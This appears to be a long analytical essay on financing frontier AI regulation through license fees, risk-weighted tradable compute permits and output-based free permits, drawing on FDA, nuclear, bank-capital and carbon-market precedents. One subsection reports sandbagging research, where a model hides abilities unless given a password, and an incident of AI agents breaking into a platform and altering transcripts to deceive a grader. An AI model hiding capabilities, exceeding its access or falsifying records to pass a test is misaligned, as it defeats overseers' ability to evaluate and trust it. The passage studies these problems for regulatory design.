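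A 2024 model bill comes closest to the full design. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research organization, wrote it for Congress, and Mowshowitz went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*. A new federal agency would sort AI systems into four tiers, at first partly by training compute. Systems below 10^24 FLOP would face no restrictions, and those in the third tier and above would need separate licenses (the bill calls them permits) for the hardware, the training run, possession of the finished model and its release. A substantial change to the model would require a new application. The agency could charge application fees, with exemptions for research, open-source projects and fast-track applicants, and support for small businesses.

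The model bill did not set fee amounts. Mowshowitz commented that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous, and the arithmetic above suggests that a fee limited to the agency's costs would not matter much to a frontier developer. It could matter to a smaller company that often changes its product, because the company would have to file so many applications. An agency that charges per application also earns more when it treats more changes as substantial. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), which replaced the 2024 version, bases licenses on independent private audits, so more of the examination would take place outside the government.

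New York has enacted a fee. Under the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the supervising office's costs. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue owe a share. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, has broad authority to write rules and enforce the act.

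The department must assess developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, so the department must decide how to divide the costs. It could base the shares on revenue, compute or the number of models, or charge every developer the same amount.

New York requires a developer to file a statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts, and to renew it at least every two years. Like the filing and fee in the Illinois law, this is not a license, since the developer needs nobody's approval to train. The penalties are light for companies of this size. A developer that failed to file for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, and the office could also levy an amount equal to any unpaid assessment, in addition to anything else the act allows. A separate New York State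 Senate bill includes license fees, but its definition of an advanced AI system starts with software that autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence, which could cover far more than frontier training.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill from June 2026, would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards body in the Commerce Department, with both public money and fees. It would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors. CAISI could also collect fees from large frontier developers and from private verification organizations. These verifiers would need a license from CAISI, though AI models would not. Roll Call reports that the verifiers' license fees would come on top of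 the $100 million. Every large developer would have to hire at least one verifier to assess how well it controls catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

### Four ways to divide the budget

A regulator can charge every developer the same fee, bill each one for the hours its reviews take, or divide its budget among them in proportion to revenue or compute. This table shows how each method would split a $100m budget among developers A, B and C, assuming annual revenues of $30bn, $15bn and $5bn. A and B are each assumed to submit one model and C two, with all four taking equally long to review.

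| Basis of the fee | A | B | C | How a developer can pay less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33m | $33m | $33m | Merge with another developer, if the fee is per company |
| Hours of review | $25m | $25m | $50m | Submit fewer models and avoid the examiners |
| Revenue | $60m | $30m | $10m | Book revenue in companies outside the fee base |
| Compute | $44m | $33m | $22m | Leave some compute out of the count |

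Equal shares are the easiest to administer but the worst for new companies. Suppose a fourth developer, D, plans a run of 0.1 units and expects to make $20m from it after paying for the compute. An equal share for four developers is $25m, so D stays out. If the fee is proportional to compute, D pays about $0.6m and goes ahead.

Hourly billing charges developers for the work they cause. It also makes every conversation with an examiner expensive, which discourages developers from telling the regulator about problems early. Fees based on revenue better reflect what a company can afford, but revenue is a poor guide to how much examining the company needs. A company that sells mostly advertising and trains one modest model could pay more than a specialist AI developer with the largest model in the industry.

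Basing fees on compute suits a scheme that already uses a compute threshold, and it charges the largest runs the most. However, the regulator must then verify each developer's total compute, whereas a threshold alone requires it to know only who is above the threshold. Because the fees are small, the added precision is probably not worth much unless the regulator has to collect the figures anyway.

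### Drugs, reactors and online platforms

The closest precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay a fee when they apply to sell a new drug, whatever the FDA decides. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million. Companies also pay annual fees for drugs already approved, and in return the FDA commits to target review times.

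The fees achieved their immediate aim. A 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that the FDA had increased its staff of reviewers by about three-quarters in the first eight years of the fees. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But Carpenter and colleagues found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that the number of staff explained the speed of approval, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid their salaries. On that evidence, a legislature could get the same capacity without a fee by spending $100m of public money on AI examiners, so the best argument for the fee is that legislatures are often unwilling to spend the money.

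Evidence on safety after approval is mixed. The same 2002 report found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, about 3.5 percent of the new drugs approved in 1993–2000 and about 3.1 percent of those approved in 1985–1992, a difference that may be too small to mean anything. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and colleagues, found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed the data in an earlier version of this work. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Philipson and colleagues, estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn.

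The deadlines caused the harm that Carpenter and colleagues found, and a fee alone would not. But companies that pay for a regulator tend to ask for deadlines in return, and AI developers have even more to gain from speed than drug companies do. A mistake may also be harder to undo in AI, because the FDA can have a drug withdrawn but nobody can recall a model whose parameters are on thousands of private computers.

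Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. User fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its new targets with the industry, and both sides know that a lapse would force layoffs. The industry's influence has been clearest in the limits on how the FDA could spend the fees. Until the 2002 renewal, the FDA could use them to review new drugs but not to monitor the safety of drugs after approval. An AI regulator funded by license fees could similarly have plenty of money for quick approvals but little for monitoring how models behave after release.

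The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly its whole budget from the companies it licenses, apart from certain activities that Congress has excluded. It bills applicants and operators by the hour for specific reviews and inspections, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025, and recovers most of the remaining costs through annual fees, which exceed $5 million for each operating power reactor. This protects the regulator's income, but it has caused problems for both existing reactors and new designs. When old reactors close, the remaining ones have to share the common costs, and in 2019 Congress capped their annual fee. Companies with new designs had to pay for the hours the Commission spent learning to understand them. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for advanced reactors, and the resulting rate is less than half the normal one. AI developers would probably also object to paying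 for the time a regulator spends learning about their technology.

The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines for supervision under its Digital Services Act. The European Commission estimates its annual costs and divides them among the services, mainly by number of EU users, but no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, and the others make up the difference. Meta objected that it was paying for rivals with large audiences and no profits. Several leading AI developers have lost money for years, so a cap based on profit would be a poor choice for an AI fee.

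Meta and TikTok challenged the fee in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on what they owed. The Commission had used the individual fee decisions to set out its method for counting users, but the law required it to do so in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. American courts apply different rules, but New York would be wise to publish a formula for its pro rata shares in a formal regulation before it sends the first invoice.

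### Avoiding the fee and influencing the regulator

A company could try to avoid the fee by moving its AI work into a separate firm. New York adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so using an ordinary subsidiary wouldn't help. The July 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability. A large company could still finance a developer it doesn't control.

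A company can also fall outside New York's revenue test without restructuring. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new company with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue owes nothing, even if it trains the largest model in the world. SB 1047's tests would have covered that company because they used the compute and cost of the training run. The fee is too small to cause much bunching below either kind of threshold. The safety duties that start at the same threshold give developers a stronger reason to stay under it.

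New York's fee is harder to avoid by moving than a tax based on where training happens, because the state's act covers models that developers train, deploy or operate there. A developer would have to give up its New York customers to escape the fee.

A regulator funded by only a few developers also has to worry about losing one. In the table above, A pays $60m of the $100m if fees are proportional to revenue. If the regulator refuses A a license and A leaves the market, B's bill rises from $30m to $75m and C's from $10m to $25m. Both would complain to the legislature, and the regulator knows this when it considers A's application. Faivre and Cen list political capture among the limits of AI taxes, and a fee paid by three companies is more exposed to it than a tax paid by thousands.

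The usual reply is to fix the regulator's budget for several years and charge developers fees whether or not they get their licenses. Refusing a license then changes how developers split the cost, but not the regulator's income. The FDA's experience suggests that bargaining would still take place when the budget came up for renewal. A reserve fund would help then, as would some public money, as in the House draft, because the regulator could keep working while the legislature and the industry argued. SB 1047 made spending depend on the legislature, which would have kept developers from paying the division directly for favorable treatment but would also have let them lobby the legislature to appropriate nothing.

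Established developers may support a fee because it keeps others out. If D joins under equal shares, A's bill falls from $33m to $25m, but A still prefers to keep D out if the competition would cost it more than the roughly $8m it saves. Fees in proportion to revenue or compute remove most of this barrier, and waivers can remove the rest. The FDA, for example, waives the fee for a small company's first application, and it counts the employees of affiliates when deciding which companies are small.

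Fee waivers don't reduce the cost of preparing an application or stop examiners from favoring companies they know. The 2024 model bill would have let the agency weigh an applicant's resources and reputation, and Mowshowitz worried that officials could use this discretion to lock out newcomers. Such discretion seems a larger barrier to them than any plausible fee.

Private verifiers would reduce the regulator's workload, but they would have a worse dependence problem. Under the House draft, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, whereas it can't choose a more lenient government agency. Verifiers would therefore have a commercial reason to be lenient with their clients, and CAISI would need enough examiners of its own to notice when they were.

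## Tradable permits weighted by safety evaluations

Developers would have a stronger reason to care about an examiner's findings if those findings changed what they paid for compute. Joel Christoph, an economist and fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a scheme of this kind in a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*.

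In his scheme, a regulator first decides which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signs of capability. It caps the total compute for those runs over a given period and auctions permits for it. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk that people will misuse its models. Their results determine a risk weight:

Permits needed = risk weight × compute used

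A developer with a weight of 0.5 needs one permit for every two units of compute, and a developer with a weight of 2 needs two permits for every unit. Developers can trade permits with each other. The regulator enforces the rules through random audits and penalties that rise with repeated violations, and the auction revenue helps to pay for audits in countries that lack the capacity for them. (The similarly named *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposal would cap inference compute instead and give the permits away.)

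The article sketches the design without giving figures for the cap, the weights or the penalties. Even "high-stakes run" could cover a wide range of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, and the four that would prohibit training above a set limit place that limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The main attraction of weighting permits is that a good evaluation would save a developer money. Christoph complains that spending on safety is now largely discretionary, and weighting would let that spending reduce the permit bill. This resembles the discount for audited developers that Jensen favored in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is only a rough guide to risk. Weighting partly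 answers this objection by distinguishing a careful developer's FLOP from a careless one's, which a plain cap does not do.

Trading allocates scarce compute to the developers willing to pay the most for it, which produces the savings described earlier. But these are the developers that expect the most profit, so an advertising company could outbid a medical one.

### What the weights do to the cap

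In the three-developer example, a cap of 12 units with trade left A, B and C with 6, 4 and 2 units at a permit price of $2bn. Suppose an evaluator now gives A a weight of one half and the others a weight of 1. If a permit costs p, in billions of dollars, each unit costs A an extra p/2, so A buys 8 − p/2 units. B buys 6 − p and C buys 4 − p. The permits they need must add up to 12:

½(8 − p/2) + (6 − p) + (4 − p) = 12

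The permit price falls to about $0.9bn, and actual compute rises to about 15.8 units.

| Weights and permits issued | A | B | C | Total units | Permit price | Auction revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1, 12 permits | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | $2bn | $24bn |
| A at ½, 12 permits | 7.6 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 15.8 | $0.9bn | $10.7bn |
| B at 2, 12 permits | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | $2bn | $24bn |
| A and B at ½, 12 permits | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | $0 | $0 |
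| A at ½, 8.6 permits | 6.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 12 | $2.4bn | $20.6bn |

The lower weight raises A's profit after paying for compute and permits from $18bn to about $28.5bn, so A would spend up to $10.5bn on safety work to earn that weight. B and C also benefit, because A needs fewer permits and the permit price falls. They use 2.2 of the 3.8 extra units, although neither has become any safer.

If A's compute really is half as dangerous as the others', total risk stays at the equivalent of 12 ordinary units. Under the plain cap it would have been 9, since A's 6 units would have been only as dangerous as 3 ordinary ones. The extra compute allowed under the scheme therefore cancels the reduction in risk from A's safety improvement. If the evaluator is wrong and A's compute is as dangerous as everyone else's, the industry takes on 31 percent more risk than the regulator intended. The permit price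 falls by the same amount whether or not the evaluator is right, so the regulator can't use it to detect the error.

Generous weights for several developers can remove the limit. If B also gets a weight of one half, the three developers need only 11 permits for all the compute they want. Permits then become worthless, compute returns to 18 units, and a low weight no longer saves anyone money. Christoph notes that the European carbon market had too many permits in its early years and prices crashed. Lenient evaluators could cause the same problem even if the regulator issued no extra permits.

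The regulator could respond by issuing fewer permits as the weights fall. To hold actual compute at 12 units with A's weight at one half, it would issue about 8.6 permits. A's good evaluation then makes permits more expensive for B and C, which gives them a reason to improve their own safety and to dispute A's result.

A weight on total compute also does not limit the size of each run. With the discount and 12 permits, A can train a model of 7.6 units, compared with 6 under the plain cap. If the industry's most capable model creates most of the new danger, half the weight may not make up for the larger model.

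### What banks did with risk weights

Christoph cites bank capital rules as proof that regulators can tolerate this kind of difficulty and concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none, but the banks' record only partly supports him.

A bank must fund some of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The first international Basel agreement, in 1988, required capital equal to 8 percent of a bank's assets, with each asset multiplied by a risk weight. Company loans had a weight of 100 percent and most home mortgages 50 percent, so $100m of company loans needed $8m of capital and $100m of mortgages needed $4m. But a loan to a shaky company paid more interest than a loan to a solid one and needed no more capital. The second agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, therefore let banks use their own models, once supervisors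 had approved them, to estimate each borrower's chance of default.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) examines how this worked in Germany, using records of individual loans. Banks moved to the new system in stages, which let the researchers compare loans under both sets of rules over the same period. For loans under the new rules, the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. These loans defaulted more often than loans under the old rules, even though they had lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about risks that their official estimates left out.

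Banks also seem to understate risk most when they most need low estimates. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different American banks' risk estimates for the same shared loans and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A developer short of permits would have a similar incentive to understate risk.

Independent evaluators would set Christoph's weights, rather than the developers' own models, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But errors in the weights would be hard to detect. Researchers could detect the German banks' errors because many borrowers default every year. Catastrophes caused by AI are rare or have never happened, so researchers have no comparable record for checking whether a weight of 0.5 should have been 1. The evaluator also has to combine quite different dangers, such as help with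 biological weapons and loss of human control, into one number.

The Basel Committee, which writes the international bank rules, later added two backstops. One is a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure, calculated without risk weights. The other, agreed in 2017, stops a bank from using its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard weights.

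Both ideas would work for compute. If no developer's weight could fall below 0.725, 12 permits could not allow more than about 16.6 units, however lenient the evaluators were. If only A were at that minimum, compute would rise to 13.9 units. A second cap on actual FLOP would be simpler. Either backstop limits the harm from bad weights but also reduces the reward for a developer that really is much safer than its rivals.

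### Who would pay the evaluator

Bank rules have relied on outside evaluators too. Under the second Basel agreement, banks without approved models could base some risk weights on credit ratings, which the borrower usually pays for. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Falling house prices would have caused downgrades even if the ratings had been honest, but the commission also blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings.

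*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence that payment matters, from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

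AI developers have begun to hire evaluators themselves. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1bn over five years to act as an evaluator. That would be $200m a year, twice the regulator's budget in the earlier fee example. A firm paid this way would have the same reason to be lenient as the private verifiers in the House draft. The evaluation nonprofit METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that one of its funders has ties to Anthropic, so charitable funding doesn't end arguments about independence.

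The Gujarat design seems the best model here. The regulator would choose the evaluators and pay them from the auction revenue, 1 percent of which would be more than $100m even at the reduced total of $10.7bn. One source of bias would remain because few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them might later want jobs with the developers.

### Choosing a weight before the model exists

A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance, but nobody can test the model until it is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that compute thresholds could trigger a risk assessment before a training run starts. An assessment at that stage can cover the developer's plans, its security and its previous models, but not what the new model will be able to do.

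The regulator could base the weight on the developer's record. The record is a reasonable guide to things that depend on the company, such as its protection against theft and its handling of incidents, but less so to dangerous abilities that first appear in a larger model. A new company has no record, so it needs a default weight. A high default would protect established developers from competition, while a low one would encourage a developer with a bad record to start again under another name.

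Spending on safety is also known in advance, or at least promised, but is hard to measure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic's estimate of its own safety share, about 6 percent of research compute, relies on best-effort labels for a single week. If each extra percentage point of safety share lowered a developer's weight, developers would label many ordinary experiments as safety research.

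The regulator could also set a provisional weight and correct it after training, but by then there may be no permits left. Suppose A trains its 7.6 units with 3.8 permits, and the evaluator then raises its weight from one half to 1. A now needs 3.8 more permits, but B and C have already used all the others. The regulator would have to issue new ones or subtract them from the next period's cap, and in either case A has already trained the model.

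A safer design would require a full permit for every unit of compute at the start and return half of the permits after a good evaluation. The cap would hold while the new model's risks were still unknown, although the returned permits would add to the compute available in the next period. Developers would have to tie up billions of dollars for months, which would be hardest on small developers. The regulator could shorten the wait by having evaluators test the model at several points during training and adjust the weight for the remaining compute.

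### Tuning models to the test

Once a test result is worth billions of dollars, developers have a reason to train their models for the test. The regulator wants some of this training. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon because its developer prepared it for an evaluation on that subject, the world is safer. Training for the test becomes a problem when the model improves only on the test.

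*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that a developer could deliberately train a language model to hide particular abilities unless the user supplies a password. Such a model could look harmless to an evaluator but still provide dangerous knowledge to anyone with the password. An evaluator who can inspect or retrain the model is more likely to find hidden abilities than one who can only send it questions, so the weight should probably depend on how much access the developer gives.

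A developer can also keep submitting versions of a model until one passes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) identified 27 private model versions that Meta tested on a popular chatbot ranking before releasing Llama 4. That ranking measured what users liked rather than safety, but the same method would work on a safety test. If an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits 27 independent versions has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one through. The regulator would have to record every attempt, not just the best one.

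The model may interfere with the test even if the developer is honest. The American Conservative recounts that in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform and then altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader. A permit weight based on an automated score would then be a poor measure of the model's safety.

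Secret tests that change every year are harder to train for. But developers need to know what will lower their weight, or they can't plan the safety work that the scheme is supposed to reward. A compromise would be to publish the standards and the dangers being tested for in advance, and keep the individual test questions secret.

### Random audits and rising penalties

Christoph wants compliance to be cheaper than evasion, rather than having the regulator police every run in real time. Suppose a developer can save $2bn by hiding one unit of compute, and an audit has a one-in-five chance of finding it. The penalty must then exceed $10bn to make hiding unprofitable on average. A developer worth $5bn can't pay that much, so deterring it would require a chance of discovery above 40 percent.

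Escalating penalties punish a first violation least. They suit a factory that might pollute every year, because a violation now raises its penalties for later ones. They are weaker against a developer that thinks one hidden training run will put it permanently ahead of its rivals. The first penalty for a large hidden run should therefore be severe, perhaps including a ban on using the model.

Random audits also have a mixed record. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues returned to Gujarat, where the environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate for some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because the regulator already had a good idea which plants polluted most.

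*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so auditors could check every declared run rather than a sample. Random checks make more sense for runs that developers report as below the threshold, since Christoph warns that developers may split up their work to avoid needing permits. He also worries that governments might use the monitoring system to spy on private innovation, and that danger grows as inspectors visit more companies with no frontier models.

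### Paying for audits abroad

Christoph would spend auction revenue on audit capacity, evaluation infrastructure and other safety work in countries that lack them. Most countries depend on a few others for chips and cloud services and have little influence over the most advanced systems. One percent of a $24bn auction would be $240m, more than twice the $100m annual budget assumed for the fee-funded regulator. But a legislature would have to agree to send the money abroad, and it would have plenty of domestic uses for the money.

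The revenue would also depend on the weights. In the example, it falls from $24bn to $10.7bn when A's weight drops to one half, and to zero when B's weight also drops to one half. If foreign audit offices received a fixed share of the revenue, they would lose money by finding developers safe, the opposite of the bias that arises when developers pay. The multi-year budget and reserve fund suggested for a fee-funded regulator would help with both problems.

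Christoph also suggests that groups of countries recognize each other's audits, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat the same evaluation in each country. This would save much scarce expertise. However, if the developer could choose the country, it would pick the one with the most lenient auditors, so the participating regulators would have to choose instead.

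## Free permits in proportion to output

Unlike Christoph, who would auction compute permits, Bornstein and Bedi would give them away, with the most going to the companies that already use the most compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes their scheme and formally models how a company would respond to it. They want to save energy and help academics and small companies compete, as the title of the conference version suggests: *Position: We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*. They don't aim to slow frontier training, and they exempt training from the cap.

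### The allocation formula

Each year a government body would give permits to every company whose compute use exceeds a set amount. A permit covers some quantity of power, such as one megawatt, for running AI models for customers. Companies can sell permits or save them for later years, and any company that uses more power than its permits cover pays a heavy penalty. Company i receives

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

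Aᵢ is the number of permits. Oᵢ is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi define as the FLOP it uses. B is an industry benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. Existing carbon markets base such benchmarks on the industry average or on the most efficient tenth of producers. Cᵢ is an "assistance factor", normally 1. The regulator could raise it for a company that runs on hydropower, for example, or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

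Suppose a company uses 4 units of inference compute a year (a unit is still 10^27 FLOP), the benchmark is 100 megawatts per unit, and C is 1. The company receives 400 one-megawatt permits. If its own data centers need 125 megawatts per unit, those permits cover only 3.2 units, so the company must buy 100 more or serve fewer customers. A rival that has the same output but needs only 80 megawatts per unit can sell 80 permits or expand to 5 units.

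The formula contains no industry-wide total. If every company matches the benchmark and C is 1, they all receive exactly enough permits for the compute they already use, however much that is. If they all need 125 megawatts per unit and the regulator updates their output every year, compute falls to 80 percent of its starting level in the first year and 64 percent in the second, and keeps falling until the companies become more efficient. If they all need 80 megawatts, compute can grow by 25 percent a year. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve and total FLOP to fall as a result. But if the benchmark and the companies' power needs per unit fall at the same rate, their permits still cover the same amount of compute.

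The regulator could cap the total number of permits by scaling down everyone's allocation. The EU carbon market does this with a correction factor, which was 0.9427 in 2013 and then fell by 1.74 percent a year.

The formula also rewards companies for using less power per FLOP but not for using fewer FLOP. A company that installs more efficient chips has permits left over, but if it finds a way to answer the same questions with half the FLOP, its measured output halves and it receives half as many permits the next time the regulator updates the figures. A benchmark for power per answer would avoid this, though answers differ enormously in difficulty.

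### The proof and its assumptions

Bornstein and Bedi model a company that wants accurate predictions and low costs. Without the scheme, it chooses the amount of compute x that maximizes

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as x grows, at a rate set by k. The second is the cost of compute, at price a per FLOP. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under the scheme the company has free permits for F FLOP and can sell permits for y FLOP at a price b. A negative y means that it buys. It now maximizes

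u(x, y) = −x^(−k) − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F

Its best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller than before whenever b is positive. The company can't sell a permit that it uses, so each FLOP costs a + b even though the permits were free. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, compute falls from 10 to 5. The size of the free allocation doesn't affect this. A company with permits for 8 sells 3, and one with permits for 3 buys 2.

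The shape of the error term matters little, since almost any company uses less of something when its price rises. The term is an odd choice for inference, though, because most of a chatbot's compute goes into serving more customers rather than making each answer more accurate. Bornstein and Bedi also assume a constant cost per FLOP, full compliance, and a single year with no saved permits. They leave out competition between companies and don't model training as a separate use of compute.

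The proof depends most on a positive permit price. Bornstein and Bedi take the price b as given and let the company trade as much as it likes, without checking that anyone would take the other side of the trade. If every company in the example received permits for 10, they would all want to sell 5 and nobody would buy. The price would fall to zero and compute would return to 10. The same omission affects their finding that the scheme can leave a company better off. In the example, that requires free permits for more than about 6.7, but if all companies are alike and the market clears, they have permits for only 5 on average.

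The proof also treats F as a fixed number, whereas the allocation formula makes it depend on the company's output, which is x itself. Suppose each FLOP a company uses earns it free permits for r further FLOP, and that it values those as highly as permits it holds today. The permit cost of a FLOP is then b(1 − r), and the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a + b(1 − r)))^(1/(k+1))

For a company at the benchmark, r is 1, so x is 10 and the scheme has no effect on its compute. For the inefficient company described earlier, r is 0.8 and x is 7.9. For its efficient rival, r is 1.25 and x is 20, twice as much as without the scheme. If the new permits arrive a year later and the benchmark company discounts them at 10 percent, it cuts its compute to about 8.9, still well above the 5 in the proof.

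### A subsidy for using compute

Economists know this problem from pollution policy. Fischer (2001), in *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, showed that permits allocated by output combine a price on emissions with a subsidy for production. Companies still have a reason to pollute less per unit of output, but a weaker reason to cut output. If the regulator fixes the emissions rate, total emissions are higher than under an ordinary emissions price. If it fixes total emissions instead, the permit price rises, because companies must make up for the extra output by cutting their emissions rates further.

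That is sensible for some purposes. Fischer's examples include the American rules on leaded gasoline, which from 1982 set an average lead content and let refineries trade credits to meet it. The standard fell from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 grams by 1986. The government wanted cleaner gasoline but didn't particularly want people to buy less of it. A government is in a similar position if it wants AI to use less electricity per FLOP, but not if it wants less compute.

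Suppose the units in the three-developer example are inference compute and the three companies are equally efficient. The table compares a fixed allocation with two that depend on current use, again valuing next year's permits the same as this year's.

| Free allocation | A | B | C | Total units | Permit price | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 permits, fixed shares | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | $2bn | $6bn |
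| 12 permits, shared by current use | 5.3 | 4 | 2.7 | 12 | $6bn | $6.4bn |
| One permit per unit used | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | no effect | $0 |

The last row applies the formula with every firm at the benchmark. In the middle row, the total stays the same, but the permit price triples because using compute now earns permits. The subsidy is also uneven. When A uses another unit, nearly half of the permits it gains come out of its own allocation, so the unit costs it a net $2.7bn in permits, compared with $1.3bn for C. Some compute therefore moves from A to C, although A has the more valuable use for it. *Output-Based Allocation of Environmental Policy Revenues and Imperfect Competition* likewise reports that when a few firms have large market shares, the subsidy is smaller than a fixed rebate would give and production shifts inefficiently between firms.

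A fixed allocation avoids all this. In a competitive market, companies make the same production choices whether they buy their permits at auction or receive a fixed number free, which Fowlie (2012) calls the "independence property" in *Updating the Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Permits*. This no longer holds when future permits depend on current production. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a fixed allocation called grandfathering, which gives each company a share of its historical level. They prefer benchmarks because grandfathering gives companies less reason to invest in efficient technology, but their proof fits grandfathering better.

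### Free permits in the EU carbon market

Fixed allocations have faults too, as the EU's carbon market shows. The EU has given away carbon permits since 2005, and until 2012 it gave away almost all of them, mostly on the basis of past emissions. The European Court of Auditors found in *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) that companies received more permits every year than they needed. After the 2008 recession cut production, the surplus grew, the permit price collapsed and companies had less reason to reduce emissions.

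Over-allocation means that a company has more permits than it needs, but a company can make a windfall profit even without a surplus. An electricity company that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it, so it adds the permit's value to its prices even though the permit cost it nothing. The EU stopped most free allocation to power companies in 2013 for this reason, but industry kept receiving most of its permits free.

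CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* estimates that 15 industrial sectors in 19 countries made between €30bn and more than €50bn in extra profits from 2008 to 2019, with iron and steel gaining the most. The total includes gains from over-allocation and higher prices, as well as money saved by using cheap foreign carbon credits. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, commissioned the study, but the think tank Bruegel, using data to 2024, also finds that metal, mineral, chemical and paper firms often received more permits than they had emissions.

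Most of this evidence comes from permits based on past activity, and in that respect it favors Bornstein and Bedi. A company whose permits depend on its current output can't keep a surplus after closing half its factories, and it has less reason to raise prices, because it gets more permits by selling more. So a regulator that gives permits away has to accept either larger windfalls or a weaker cut. If the three developers got their 12 permits free in fixed shares, they would hold an asset worth $24bn and could charge customers as if they had paid for it.

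The EU also tried a compromise. From 2013 a factory's permits still depended mainly on its historical output, but it lost half of them if its production fell below 50 percent of that level, with further cuts at 25 and 10 percent. In a 2014 working paper, Branger, Ponssard and colleagues describe a cement plant that would normally run at 40 percent. It can double its free permits by raising production to 50 percent, which gains it €3.25m, while the extra emissions cost it only €0.72m. The published version, *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (2015), estimates that the thresholds led to 6.4 million extra tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, in 2012, or 5 percent of EU output. The thresholds reduced free allocation by 4 percent, whereas a simple output-based rule would have reduced it by 32 percent. Branger and colleagues therefore recommend output-based permits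 for cement as a stopgap, although they consider auctions combined with a carbon charge at the border more efficient.

Companies could inflate their reported output more easily with compute than with cement, because compute doesn't have to be stored or shipped. A company could run its model on pointless requests and report the FLOP as output. For the efficient company described earlier, this would be profitable once the permits for a unit of compute cost more than $4bn, since each wasted unit costs $1bn to run and earns a quarter more permits than it uses up. An auditor can count FLOP fairly well but would struggle to tell whether the requests were genuine.

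### Why give the permits away?

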